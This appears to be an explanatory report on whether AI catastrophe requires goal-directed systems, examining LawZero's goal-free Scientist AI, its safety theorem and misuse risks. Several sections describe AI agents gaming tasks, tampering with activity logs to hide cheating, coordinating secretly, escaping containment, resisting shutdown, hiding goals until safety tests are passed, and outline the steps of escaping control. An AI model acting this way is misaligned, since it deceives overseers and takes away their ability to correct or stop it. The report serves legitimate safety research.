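# Catastrophic harm from capable AI systems that have no goals of their own

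## What it means for a capable AI system to have no goals

Much of the research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns systems that pursue goals. The usual worry is that a system more capable than people, pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, would resist correction and take control of whatever it needed. Some researchers conclude that AI systems should be built without goals. They think a system that preferred no outcome in the world to any other could be safe however capable it was. In this report, "goal-free" describes such a system.

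A predictor, for example, is a system that only returns probabilities for statements, given some context. Suppose one can handle any factual question. An engineer enters the drawings of a bridge and the statement "this bridge will carry a 60-tonne lorry", and the predictor returns 0.97. It sends no messages, keeps no record of the exchange and has no preference about whether the lorry gets across. It could still contribute to a catastrophe in at least four ways.

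A predictor with no goals could be confidently wrong about something that many people act on. If every health ministry in the world asked it whether a new vaccine was safe, and it gave a probability of 0.999 when the vaccine was dangerous, that one error would affect billions of people.

A predictor could provide hazardous knowledge. Someone trying to make a pathogen more contagious could ask it about one laboratory step after another, and each accurate answer might help them avoid a failed experiment.

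An operator could supply the goal that the predictor lacks. A short program built around the predictor, known as a scaffold, could list possible actions, use the predictor to identify the one most likely to achieve the operator's goal, carry it out and repeat the process.

Courts, firms and governments that took every hard question to the predictor might eventually lose the ability to decide anything without it, even if all its answers were good.

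People who want to build predictors know about most of these risks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a goal-free system as the safer path for AI. They also warned that its confident errors could be catastrophic in high-stakes decisions, and that a user could get help from it with designing bioweapons or turn it into an agent by querying it repeatedly and carrying out the answers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of risks by an international group of experts, also covers reliance on AI. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, the experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (unreliability and possible loss of control) and systemic risks, which include risks to human autonomy. Of these risks, only loss of control obviously requires an AI system with goals of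 its own.

### Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the research organisation LawZero in Montreal to build a goal-free system called Scientist AI. LawZero's overview of the project, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), treats agency as a matter of degree that rests on three properties: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. A system is agentic to the extent that it has a high degree of all three.

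They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and use it, which includes learning, memory and reasoning. The imaginary predictor can be arbitrarily intelligent.

Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues give the examples of a weighing scale, which can only show a weight; a chess-playing robot, which can move the pieces; and a language model connected to the internet, which can write to people, search databases and run programs. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. They also point out that a system on an isolated computer keeps some affordances as long as it can interact with its human operators.

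A system with little choice about what it outputs can still have large effects. A predictor that must return its best estimate has almost no such choice, and in that sense its affordances are tiny, but the effects of its output depend on who or what uses it. If a student reads that a dam has a 2 per cent chance of overflowing, little is likely to change. If software uses the same figure to set the floodgates, a small difference in the estimate may determine whether a town floods.

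Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred ones. Fornasiere and colleagues describe it as breaking a symmetry. Winning and losing are equivalent until someone chooses a goal, and a goal-directed system favours one over the other. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

Their second example is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, such as scans with and without a tumour, by giving each class a probability. Under the standard method of training, log likelihood, its score on each scan is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct class. Suppose that a tumour is present in 10 per cent of scans that look a certain way. If the classifier gives such scans a tumour probability of *p*, its average score is 0.1 log *p* + 0.9 log (1 − *p*), which is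 highest when *p* is exactly 0.1. Training therefore pushes the classifier only toward the true frequency, which is why Fornasiere and colleagues say that it has no goal. If the developer counts tumours double, the expression becomes 0.2 log *p* + 0.9 log (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The extra eight percentage points come from somebody's judgement that a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, not from the scans, so on the LawZero definition the classifier now has a preference.

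It is sensible for a hospital to build in this preference, and nobody fears the result. The chess engine is also harmless, because it can only play chess. Goal-directedness in this sense can be slight, and it becomes dangerous, if at all, only when combined with the other two properties.

Language models are the case of most practical interest. Like the plain classifier, a model that has learned only to predict how human texts continue prefers no outcome as a predictor of those texts. But it is easy to give such a model goals. Developers do so through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses, and through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A scaffold can also give it a goal without further training. As Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, the operator states the goal in the input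 at each step, has the model predict what a person with that goal would write, and uses the prediction as the next action. This can work because people pursue goals, so a model that imitates their writing well will often imitate that pursuit well too.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a behavioural way to tell whether a predictor has acquired a goal or is merely wrong. A system with a goal reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. Suppose a predictor misjudges the safety of chemical plants. If it rates some too high and others too low, it is making mistakes. If its errors all favour one company, and change from year to year in whatever way keeps that company open, that pattern is a sign of a goal. A predictor can be honest in the paper's sense and still be wrong, because too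 little data or a poor starting assumption can mislead it without any strategy on its part.

Not everyone accepts that a question-answering system can be free of goals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, agrees that a system can in theory be highly capable without being an agent, but argues that a system answering questions in a persisting world is still an agent whose actions are text. Even if its only goal were to keep its future prediction errors small, it would have an incentive to make the world easier to predict, for instance by nudging users toward questions with predictable answers. This is a good objection to any system whose training rewards it for how its predictions later turn out. LawZero's answer is to design training that never does this, and whether that can work is a technical question. A fair test of whether catastrophe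 requires goals, though, should assume that the designers succeed and examine what harm is still possible.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The word covers outcomes that differ a great deal, and an argument that works for one kind may fail for another.

Mass death here means millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction. Permanent loss of human control means people can no longer steer their collective future and cannot regain that ability. It could follow a war or a plague, but it could also happen without any deaths. Severe but recoverable harm ranks below both and includes a disaster that kills hundreds, or a power grid failure that costs billions but that engineers repair within a month.

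Philosophers often use a different threshold, that of existential catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, borrows Toby Ord's definition of this as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's examples are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. The definition does not match the grades above. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left civilisation able to rebuild would be mass death without being existential, while a permanent dictatorship might kill few people and still qualify.

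Legislators use a much lower threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the harm must arise from a single incident. Bales puts the cost of the WannaCry cyberattack to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million, well short of the bill's financial threshold. Most of what the law counts as catastrophic is severe but recoverable harm. The single-incident condition also excludes, almost by definition, the slow effects of reliance, such as an institution gradually losing its ability to decide for itself over thirty years.

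These grades measure only how severe an outcome is, not how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues insisted on this distinction in 2025 because an unlikely event can deserve as much worry as a likely one if it is bad enough.

### Necessary conditions and counterexamples

If goals are a necessary condition of catastrophe, then no catastrophe can happen without them. Harmless systems with goals, such as chess engines, are not evidence against this claim, because the claim is not that goals are sufficient. People say that fire requires oxygen in the same sense, since a room full of oxygen need not burn, but a fire goes out when the oxygen is removed. That statement is nearly right, but hydrogen burns in chlorine with no oxygen present, and this one counterexample is enough to refute it. Someone could rescue the statement by defining fire to exclude flames in chlorine, but it would then be a claim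 about the word "fire" rather than about how flames behave.

The published claims vary in strength. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they had described, which were mainly dangers of losing control to AI agents. They inferred that removing any one property would be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues assumed only that removing one property substantially reduces the associated risks. A single counterexample would refute the broad claim that a capable system without goals could not cause a catastrophe of any kind, but it would not refute the claim that removing a property reduces risk.

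Such a counterexample must meet three conditions. First, the AI system must have no goals. A swarm of military drones that hunted down a city's population would be a catastrophe, but it would not count, because a drone hunting a target has a goal. Second, the system must make a difference to the outcome. If terrorists use a predictor to look up train times and would have carried out the same attack with a printed timetable, the predictor contributed little to the harm. Third, the harm must be as severe as the claim specifies. Sixty deaths from a faulty diagnostic model would meet California's threshold but would not refute a claim about extinction.

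Whether a case involves goals also depends on whose goals are counted. Almost every case does if the goals of the terrorist or the company are included.

Strictly, one possible case is enough, however far-fetched, but a case that needs a long run of bad luck gives nobody a practical reason to act differently. Bales compares modelling AI threats to the way NASA studies how a mission might fail. The engineers look for failures plausible enough to be worth exploring or preventing, and do not have to prove that a part will break. The same standard is reasonable for the four routes.

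### Where the evidence comes from

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are mostly agents. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains how training makes them so. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, most of it by people who were pursuing goals as they wrote. They then apply reinforcement learning, part of which teaches the model to use software tools and deal with people to complete tasks. Genewein and colleagues see no reason for the trend to stop, because human oversight is slow and expensive and developers are under economic pressure to reduce it. The year's most vivid AI incidents therefore involve systems with goals and provide little evidence about systems without them.

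Some of the evidence about goal-free systems concerns only their designs. *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article from Be Giant, still describes LawZero's system as something researchers are building. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' formal safety argument includes a stage that labels each training text by its source, but it gives only a list of requirements for that stage, not a finished algorithm. Arguments from such a design can show what would follow if engineers met the requirements, but not how the system would behave when used by a busy ministry.

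Narrow predictive models, such as those that forecast floods or estimate credit losses, come close to having no goals. People have acted on their outputs for decades, sometimes with terrible results. But each model covers a small domain, so its failures are weak evidence of how a predictor that can answer any question would fail.

The remaining source is the use of today's general models for plain question answering, where a person asks, reads the reply and decides what to do. Studies of this use can measure how much an answer helps someone, including someone with bad intentions, but the models in them are not goal-free. Bengio notes that training on human approval makes models flatter their users, because raters often prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Flattery matters much more when a person asks whether their plan is wise than when they ask at what temperature a compound decomposes.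 The studies that bear most directly on goal-free systems are therefore those with questions of checkable fact, because a predictor with no goals would have to give the same answers.

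## The view that catastrophe requires an AI system with goals

Those who think that catastrophe requires an AI system with goals accept that a goal-free system can do harm, but they expect people to notice and correct the harm before it becomes a catastrophe. For example, if a goal-free system running a country's power grid starts doing something dangerous, engineers who notice can switch it off without resistance from the system. But if the system has a goal that being switched off would frustrate, it has a reason to stop them, and a very capable system might succeed.

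### How goals make capability dangerous

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI system could come into conflict with people just by pursuing what it was built to achieve, even if nobody gave it a bad goal. A system with the goal of curing a disease will not cure it if someone switches it off, so staying on helps it reach that goal. More money, more computers and more knowledge of what people are planning would help too. These are instrumental goals, meaning goals that help with almost any other goal, so Bengio and colleagues expect them to appear whatever the original goal was.

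A system with such goals also has a reason to hide them. As long as people can still shut it down, its best strategy is to behave well, pass safety tests and wait. Bengio and colleagues expect any bargain between people and such a system to last only until the system no longer needs them. They also note that a system that expects its developers to replace it might act early, even with poor odds, because waiting would be worse.

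A goal also gives a system a reason to carry out every step of a long plan, and to try again after a failure. To escape human control, for example, a system might have to copy itself to an outside computer, get money, pay or persuade people to do physical work, and hide what it had done. If one step failed, it would need to find another way.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that an intelligent system that could act in a vast range of ways but was not goal-directed would have no reason to use its abilities in any particular direction. If such a system controlled ten thousand valves in a chemical works, it might set some of them wrongly, but the errors would not usually add up to a disaster, and the system would not undo engineers' repairs. The argument is strong for harms that take many steps and must survive people's attempts to stop them, but weaker for harms that take only one step, such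 as flooding a city by opening the gates of a dam above it.

A more capable agent is better at finding ways around its restrictions. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power instead makes a system safer if it is trained only to give the correct probability, because its answers get closer to that probability.

Fornasiere and colleagues claim in their March 2026 overview that removing one of the three properties "substantially reduces" the risks. All this supports that cautious claim better than it supports the stronger claim that catastrophe requires all three, which would mean that removing any one prevents it.

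### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents did several things that this argument predicts. *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) describes a July test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but 1,206 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week. They planned how to cheat on their tasks, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for information in private datasets. They then tried to edit their activity logs to appear to have followed the rules.

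On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

In a post on 11 September, Bengio argued that reinforcement learning leaves a system behaving as if rewards were still coming, even after training has ended. He treats such a system as a search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and says the search improves with a larger model and longer training. He therefore thinks people can predict what the system will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. On this account, an agent cheats because cheating gets the task marked as done, hides the cheating because discovery would spoil the result, and communicates with other agents when their goals overlap. Bengio adds that words like "seek"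 are shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not depend on the systems having experiences.

The incidents are good evidence that goals can make AI systems evade restrictions, hide what they are doing and coordinate. This explanation came after the incidents, but researchers had predicted all three behaviours years earlier. However, a break-in at one company is far less severe than mass death or a permanent loss of control. The incidents also cannot show that catastrophe requires goals, because every system involved had them.

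### How the Scientist AI works

If goals are the problem, the obvious remedy is to build an equally intelligent system without them. LawZero tries to do this in four steps in its design for the Scientist AI.

The first is to label the training text. LawZero wants to attach a source to almost every claim so that the predictor doesn't pick up the writers' goals along with the facts. "The Earth is flat", which is false, would become a true record that a particular society made this claim on its website in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on it would become more likely to generate the same claim, while a predictor trained on labelled text would mostly learn more about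 the people who believe it.

The predictor has to explain these records. If a record shows that a company called its drug safe, possible causes include the drug being safe and the company wanting to sell it. A component called the Explainer proposes such causes, which must always include the truth of the claim, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. A user can therefore ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what someone would write about it. The predictor also has to explain goals expressed in the text, such as those in a blackmailer's letter, but its training gives it no incentive to write such a letter itself.

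The second step is to train the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior. A hypothesis's posterior probability combines its starting probability, called the prior, with how well it accounts for the data. LawZero's prior favours simple theories. In the 2025 version, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability.

Suppose only two theories about a drug survive, both fit the data equally well, and one is two bits longer than the other. The shorter theory gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter theory gives a 1 per cent chance of liver failure and the longer one gives 90 per cent, the predictor should estimate the chance as 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188, or about 19 per cent. A system that kept only the theory with the most weight would have estimated 1 per cent.

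Nobody can do this calculation over every possible theory, so LawZero plans to train a neural network to approximate it. The network's loss, a measure of its error, would reach zero only if all its answers matched the posterior. This does not establish that the answers would be accurate enough to rely on.

The third step is consequence invariance. Suppose developers release two versions of a predictor and keep the one whose forecasts turn out better. One version forecasts that a bank will fail, so depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. Keeping that version rewards it for causing what it predicted, and developers who did this often enough might end up with a predictor that steers events.

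In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues rule out any such signal, whether in the training objective, in the updates to the network or in the choice of which version to keep. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, but it can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. People can later add observations of what its answers led to to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records to be explained.

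The fourth step is a guardrail, which checks each answer before release. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the two estimates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it does not. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. If the designers have set the limit for this increase at 0.5, the user gets no answer.

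This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues accept that when silence is risky, the designers would need to work out the limit separately. The guardrail also relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could get a harmful answer through by rating it as safe. Bengio and colleagues devote much of their safety argument to showing that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor.

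### What consequence invariance rules out

To define consequence invariance exactly, Bengio and colleagues imagine relabelling the possible futures. A permitted relabelling, written σ, leaves the past alone and does not change any prior probability. Swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin is a simple case. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if its answers survive every such relabelling, so that for any event *y* and context *x*,

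Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*).

They illustrate this with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor gives the probability that the marker will move right. The prediction affects the outcome. If the predictor announces any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, that becomes the true probability.

A predictor with the goal of bringing the marker to 10 could exploit this by answering 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. Every answer would be correct, so nobody could detect this by checking the answers' accuracy.

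Consequence invariance does catch it. Nothing in the prior favours left or right, so swapping the two directions is a permitted relabelling. The swap turns position 5 into position −5 and a step right into a step left. An invariant predictor must therefore give a right step at 5 the same probability as a left step at −5. If *b*(*z*) is the probability it gives to a right step at position *z*, minus 1/2, the rule is

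*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

The number 10 is to the right of both 5 and −5, so the steering predictor outputs 3/4 at both positions, and *b* is 1/4 at both. But the rule requires *b*(−5) to be −1/4, so no invariant predictor can steer the marker to 10 from both sides of zero.

Bengio and colleagues point out two limits to the example. Zero is its own mirror image, so a predictor that always pushes the marker back toward zero satisfies the rule. The protection also depends on how many symmetries of this kind the predictor's language can express, which they do not analyse. The rule would also not help if both ends were harmful, because an invariant predictor could push the marker toward 10 when it is right of zero and toward −10 when it is left of zero.

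Symmetries are also harder to find in practice than on a number line, because past events usually make one outcome more likely than its opposite. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will violate it through ordinary errors that favour one outcome over its opposite. They acknowledge that even this requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour, though they think developers could design a training objective to satisfy it.

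### The safety theorem

Training a neural network involves chance, starting with the network's random initial weights. The theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

The designers choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on the extra risk they will accept. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers. In the theorem, each band consists of predictors with about the same loss.

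R_shell describes predictors before training. In each band, some fraction of randomly initialised predictors is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad describes what training does. It is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within any band. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

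If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the fraction by a trillion, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out.

The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the fraction after training is at most the product of the two. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it cannot exceed that product either. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem "is algebraic once" one grants its main assumption, that a finite C_bad exists. The proof is not in doubt, but a separate argument is needed to show that either number is small.

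The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 wrong approvals in total. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

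This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale. The theorem does not assume independence, which matters because errors often share a cause. A predictor that underestimates the danger of flattery will approve flattering replies in thousands of conversations. If that flaw alone were enough to cause the harm and 1 per cent of predictors had it, the fraction would be 1 in 100.

The paper's appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. A predictor can be wrong about a vast number of questions, and only a few combinations of errors lead to the chosen harm, so dangerous predictors should be extremely rare among those with similar loss. The appendix acknowledges that they could be much less rare if the harmful errors lie where predictors can vary a lot with little change in loss.

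The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence invariance. Training does not reward a predictor for causing harm, so it does not directly push toward dangerous predictors. It could still move toward them by accident if some feature that affects training, such as how steeply the loss changes, were more common among them.

Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would not show that it is small. The bands that matter most are the hardest to sample, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well.

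Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as an ideal one that used the exact posterior behind the same guardrail. This result depends on the accuracy argument and assumes that the ideal system would be safe. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so many answers that each carry an acceptable risk could together carry an unacceptable one.

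### How a goal might still arise

The design could fail, for example, if a goal develops inside the network even though nobody rewarded it. Training might produce a part of the network that plans toward some end of its own and gives good answers only because they keep it in use.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem holds wherever the goal came from. To cause the harm, such a predictor would still need to make a coordinated set of errors, and R_shell and C_bad already cover every predictor that does so. That is correct, but covering these predictors makes the estimates of those two numbers harder to trust. A single goal inside a network could produce thousands of coordinated errors, just as a short program can print a million digits that follow a pattern, so counting the errors may make such a predictor look rarer than it is.

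The 2025 paper gives two more reasons to think that hidden goals are unlikely. Writing a hidden agenda into a theory takes extra bits, and ten extra bits divide the theory's prior probability by 1,024. Secret planning would also take up some of the network's limited computing capacity, which would make its other predictions worse. The first reason applies to theories about the world, not to the network that approximates them, so only the second counts against a hidden goal inside the network. Its strength depends on how much capacity the planning needs.

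Auditors might also find a hidden goal by reading the system's explanations of its answers. Each explanation consists of statements in ordinary language, and the predictor has to assign them mutually consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might represent something it cannot put into words.

A broader objection is that goals might emerge once a system has enough intelligence and affordances. A predictor that can forecast what generals and criminals will do must be able to work out their plans, so it must contain much of what it would need to make its own. LawZero argues that predicting a plan does not require any preference about whether it succeeds. The network starts out random, with no coherent goals, and the posterior it trains toward has none either, so a goal would have to appear partway through training. Bengio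 and colleagues add that if the posterior did contain a model of a malicious agent, the predictor should predict that the agent will do harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

Nobody has yet trained such a system at a scale that would show whether the objection is right. But even if it is, it is a problem for the plan to build a powerful system without goals, not for the view that catastrophe requires goals. If every sufficiently powerful system acquires goals, no powerful goal-free system will exist to cause a catastrophe.

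Self-fulfilling predictions raise a different problem. Suppose a bank is sound, but its nervous depositors are watching a predictor's forecasts. If the predictor gives a 5 per cent chance of failure, few people withdraw their money and the chance is 5 per cent. If it gives 90 per cent, the rush to withdraw raises the chance to 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. A predictor that could choose between them could choose how likely the bank was to fail.

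In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor about an imaginary world in which nobody sees its answer. This removes the choice but can give the wrong forecast for the real world, where depositors do see the answer. The 2026 design instead has the predictor estimate how likely the bank is to fail for each of several possible announcements, such as 5, 10 or 90 per cent. An answer *q* is consistent if the predictor still gives *q* after accounting for the effect of announcing it. When several answers are consistent, the scaffold selects one using a rule that people have written and can inspect. The rule might select the answer with the lowest risk of harm or, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, the one that commits least about the future.

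This is a reasonable way to keep the choice out of the predictor, though Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem. But someone has to make the choice. If a rule picks 5 per cent because that saves the bank, the scaffold is acting on the rule writers' preference about what happens to the bank.

### What the theorem does not cover

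Bengio and colleagues limit their result to harm from goals that arise inside the predictor. They exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, deliberate use of an honest predictor to do harm, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They also exclude hostile queries, deliberately manipulated training data, and the effects of several predictors on one another.

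The exclusion of honest mistakes covers even catastrophic ones, because the theorem uses the posterior to measure danger. Suppose that a new industrial chemical is deadly, but nothing in the data suggests it. An honest predictor predicts that the chemical is safe, the guardrail lets the answer through, and factories around the world start using it. However many people died, the theorem would not class the predictor as dangerous, because the posterior did not predict the harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

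Misuse needs other defences. Fornasiere and colleagues think that access to the Scientist AI will have to be restricted and regulated. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only factual questions, and not how people or other agents would behave. This would block a user from asking what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. A second copy of the system could filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause significant harm. The theorem does not show that these further safeguards would work.

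*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's public statement accompanying the paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It lists misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems among the things the result does not cover.

The best-developed argument for goal-free AI is that a carefully trained predictor is unlikely to turn against people. The argument is not meant to show that catastrophe requires goals, and it leaves out confident errors, misuse and goals supplied by operators. It also does not cover an institution slowly losing the ability to decide without the predictor, which could happen even if every answer were honest and correct.

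Bengio does not think solving the problem of unwanted goals would be enough. In an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he said the guarantee covers what an AI does "of its own accord" but not what bad people do with it. He now thinks a small group using AI to take power, perhaps over the whole world, is probably more likely than a loss of control to AI, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control.

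## The view that capability in human hands is enough

On this view, a capable AI system without goals could still help cause a catastrophe if people supplied the goals and did the planning. For example, Bengio fears that a small group could use AI to take power. The AI would not need the goal of taking power, because the group would already have it.

### Moving the planning to a person

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examined the danger from AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means doing better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is accurate enough to predict what the system would gain from power over people,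 such as being able to stop them from switching it off.

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a planner without strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner unless it writes the plan to advance its own objectives, but the person who asked for the plan can still carry it out. People already make plans and understand the value of power, but they lack the advanced capability.

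In a well-known thought experiment, a very capable AI system has the single goal of making paperclips. It realises that people might switch it off and that they are made of useful atoms, so it takes over the world and turns everything into paperclips. In a modified version, the system is very good at improving paperclip production but has no grasp of strategy. Its owner, who wants power, breaks a plan into steps the system can handle, decides when to act and when to wait, hides the work from regulators, and buys more computers as the money comes in. The plan leaves everyone except the owner permanently powerless.

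The system in the modified version has a goal by LawZero's definition, though a slight one, because a system that optimises paperclip production prefers more paperclips to fewer. Replacing the optimiser with a predictor would avoid this problem. The predictor could estimate the output of each factory the owner proposed and the chance that each rival would fight back, and the owner, or a short program the owner had written, could make the choices.

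Carlsmith concentrates on systems that seek power because he thinks people could contain most other failures. He notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The owner of the paperclip factory, however, is trying to keep the system running, and will mislead inspectors and restart it after a shutdown. The resistance that makes a goal-seeking AI dangerous can therefore come from a person. This is consistent with Carlsmith's argument, because he examined only unintended behaviour by AI systems and said there were many other ways to worry about AI.

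People do make worse conspirators than an AI agent might. They can direct only a limited number of systems at once, and they have to talk to one another and move money, which leaves evidence for the police. The leading AI systems are now agents, which makes much weaker the argument some people offer that misuse is the more urgent danger because very capable tools will arrive before very capable agents.

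### How AI could spread destructive technology

The owner in the paperclip case needs the system's help throughout. But an AI system could also contribute to a catastrophe by helping people invent a weapon they could then use without it.

AI Impacts is a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Its page *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024) sets out the argument that AI increases existential risk, or x-risk, by speeding up the development of other technologies that would threaten humanity, such as engineered plagues, and putting them within reach of more people. The page adds that facing such dangers sooner makes them worse, presumably because people have less time to prepare.

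Another version of the argument is that if AI can do most of the work, a few people could carry out large projects that have always needed many workers. That need has held back projects such as genocide, which most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument does not show how large the effect would be. The effect would be smaller for a goal-free predictor than for an agent, because a predictor could replace a team's scientific advisers but not the people who run its laboratory.

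In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the need for skill has also protected people because those who have the skill rarely want to commit mass murder. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, as technical support guides someone through a computer repair. He thinks the best objection is that few such people may use AI this way, even if it would help them.

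### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. In that world, Szilard could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, students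 would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. If it had confiscated batteries, some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (now more than a billion people) or a fall of more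 than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in a year that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

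The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to attack multiplied by the fraction who would. As an invented example, suppose 30,000 experts could release a deadly plague and one in ten million would. The expected number is 0.003. If AI gave 30 million people the same ability and the fraction stayed the same, the expected number would rise to 3. If Amodei is right that experts are unusually unlikely to attack, the fraction would rise too. At one in a million, the expected number would be 30.

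People with ordinary motives can also cause a catastrophe. A country has little reason to launch a nuclear first strike if the enemy's submarines would survive to strike back. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes the submarines easy to track. Each side might then attack for fear that the other was about to. Locating a submarine from sensor readings is a prediction problem, so a predictor with no goals might provide this technology. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* also covers war, including the possibility that AI speeds up weapons development and makes great powers think they have more to lose.

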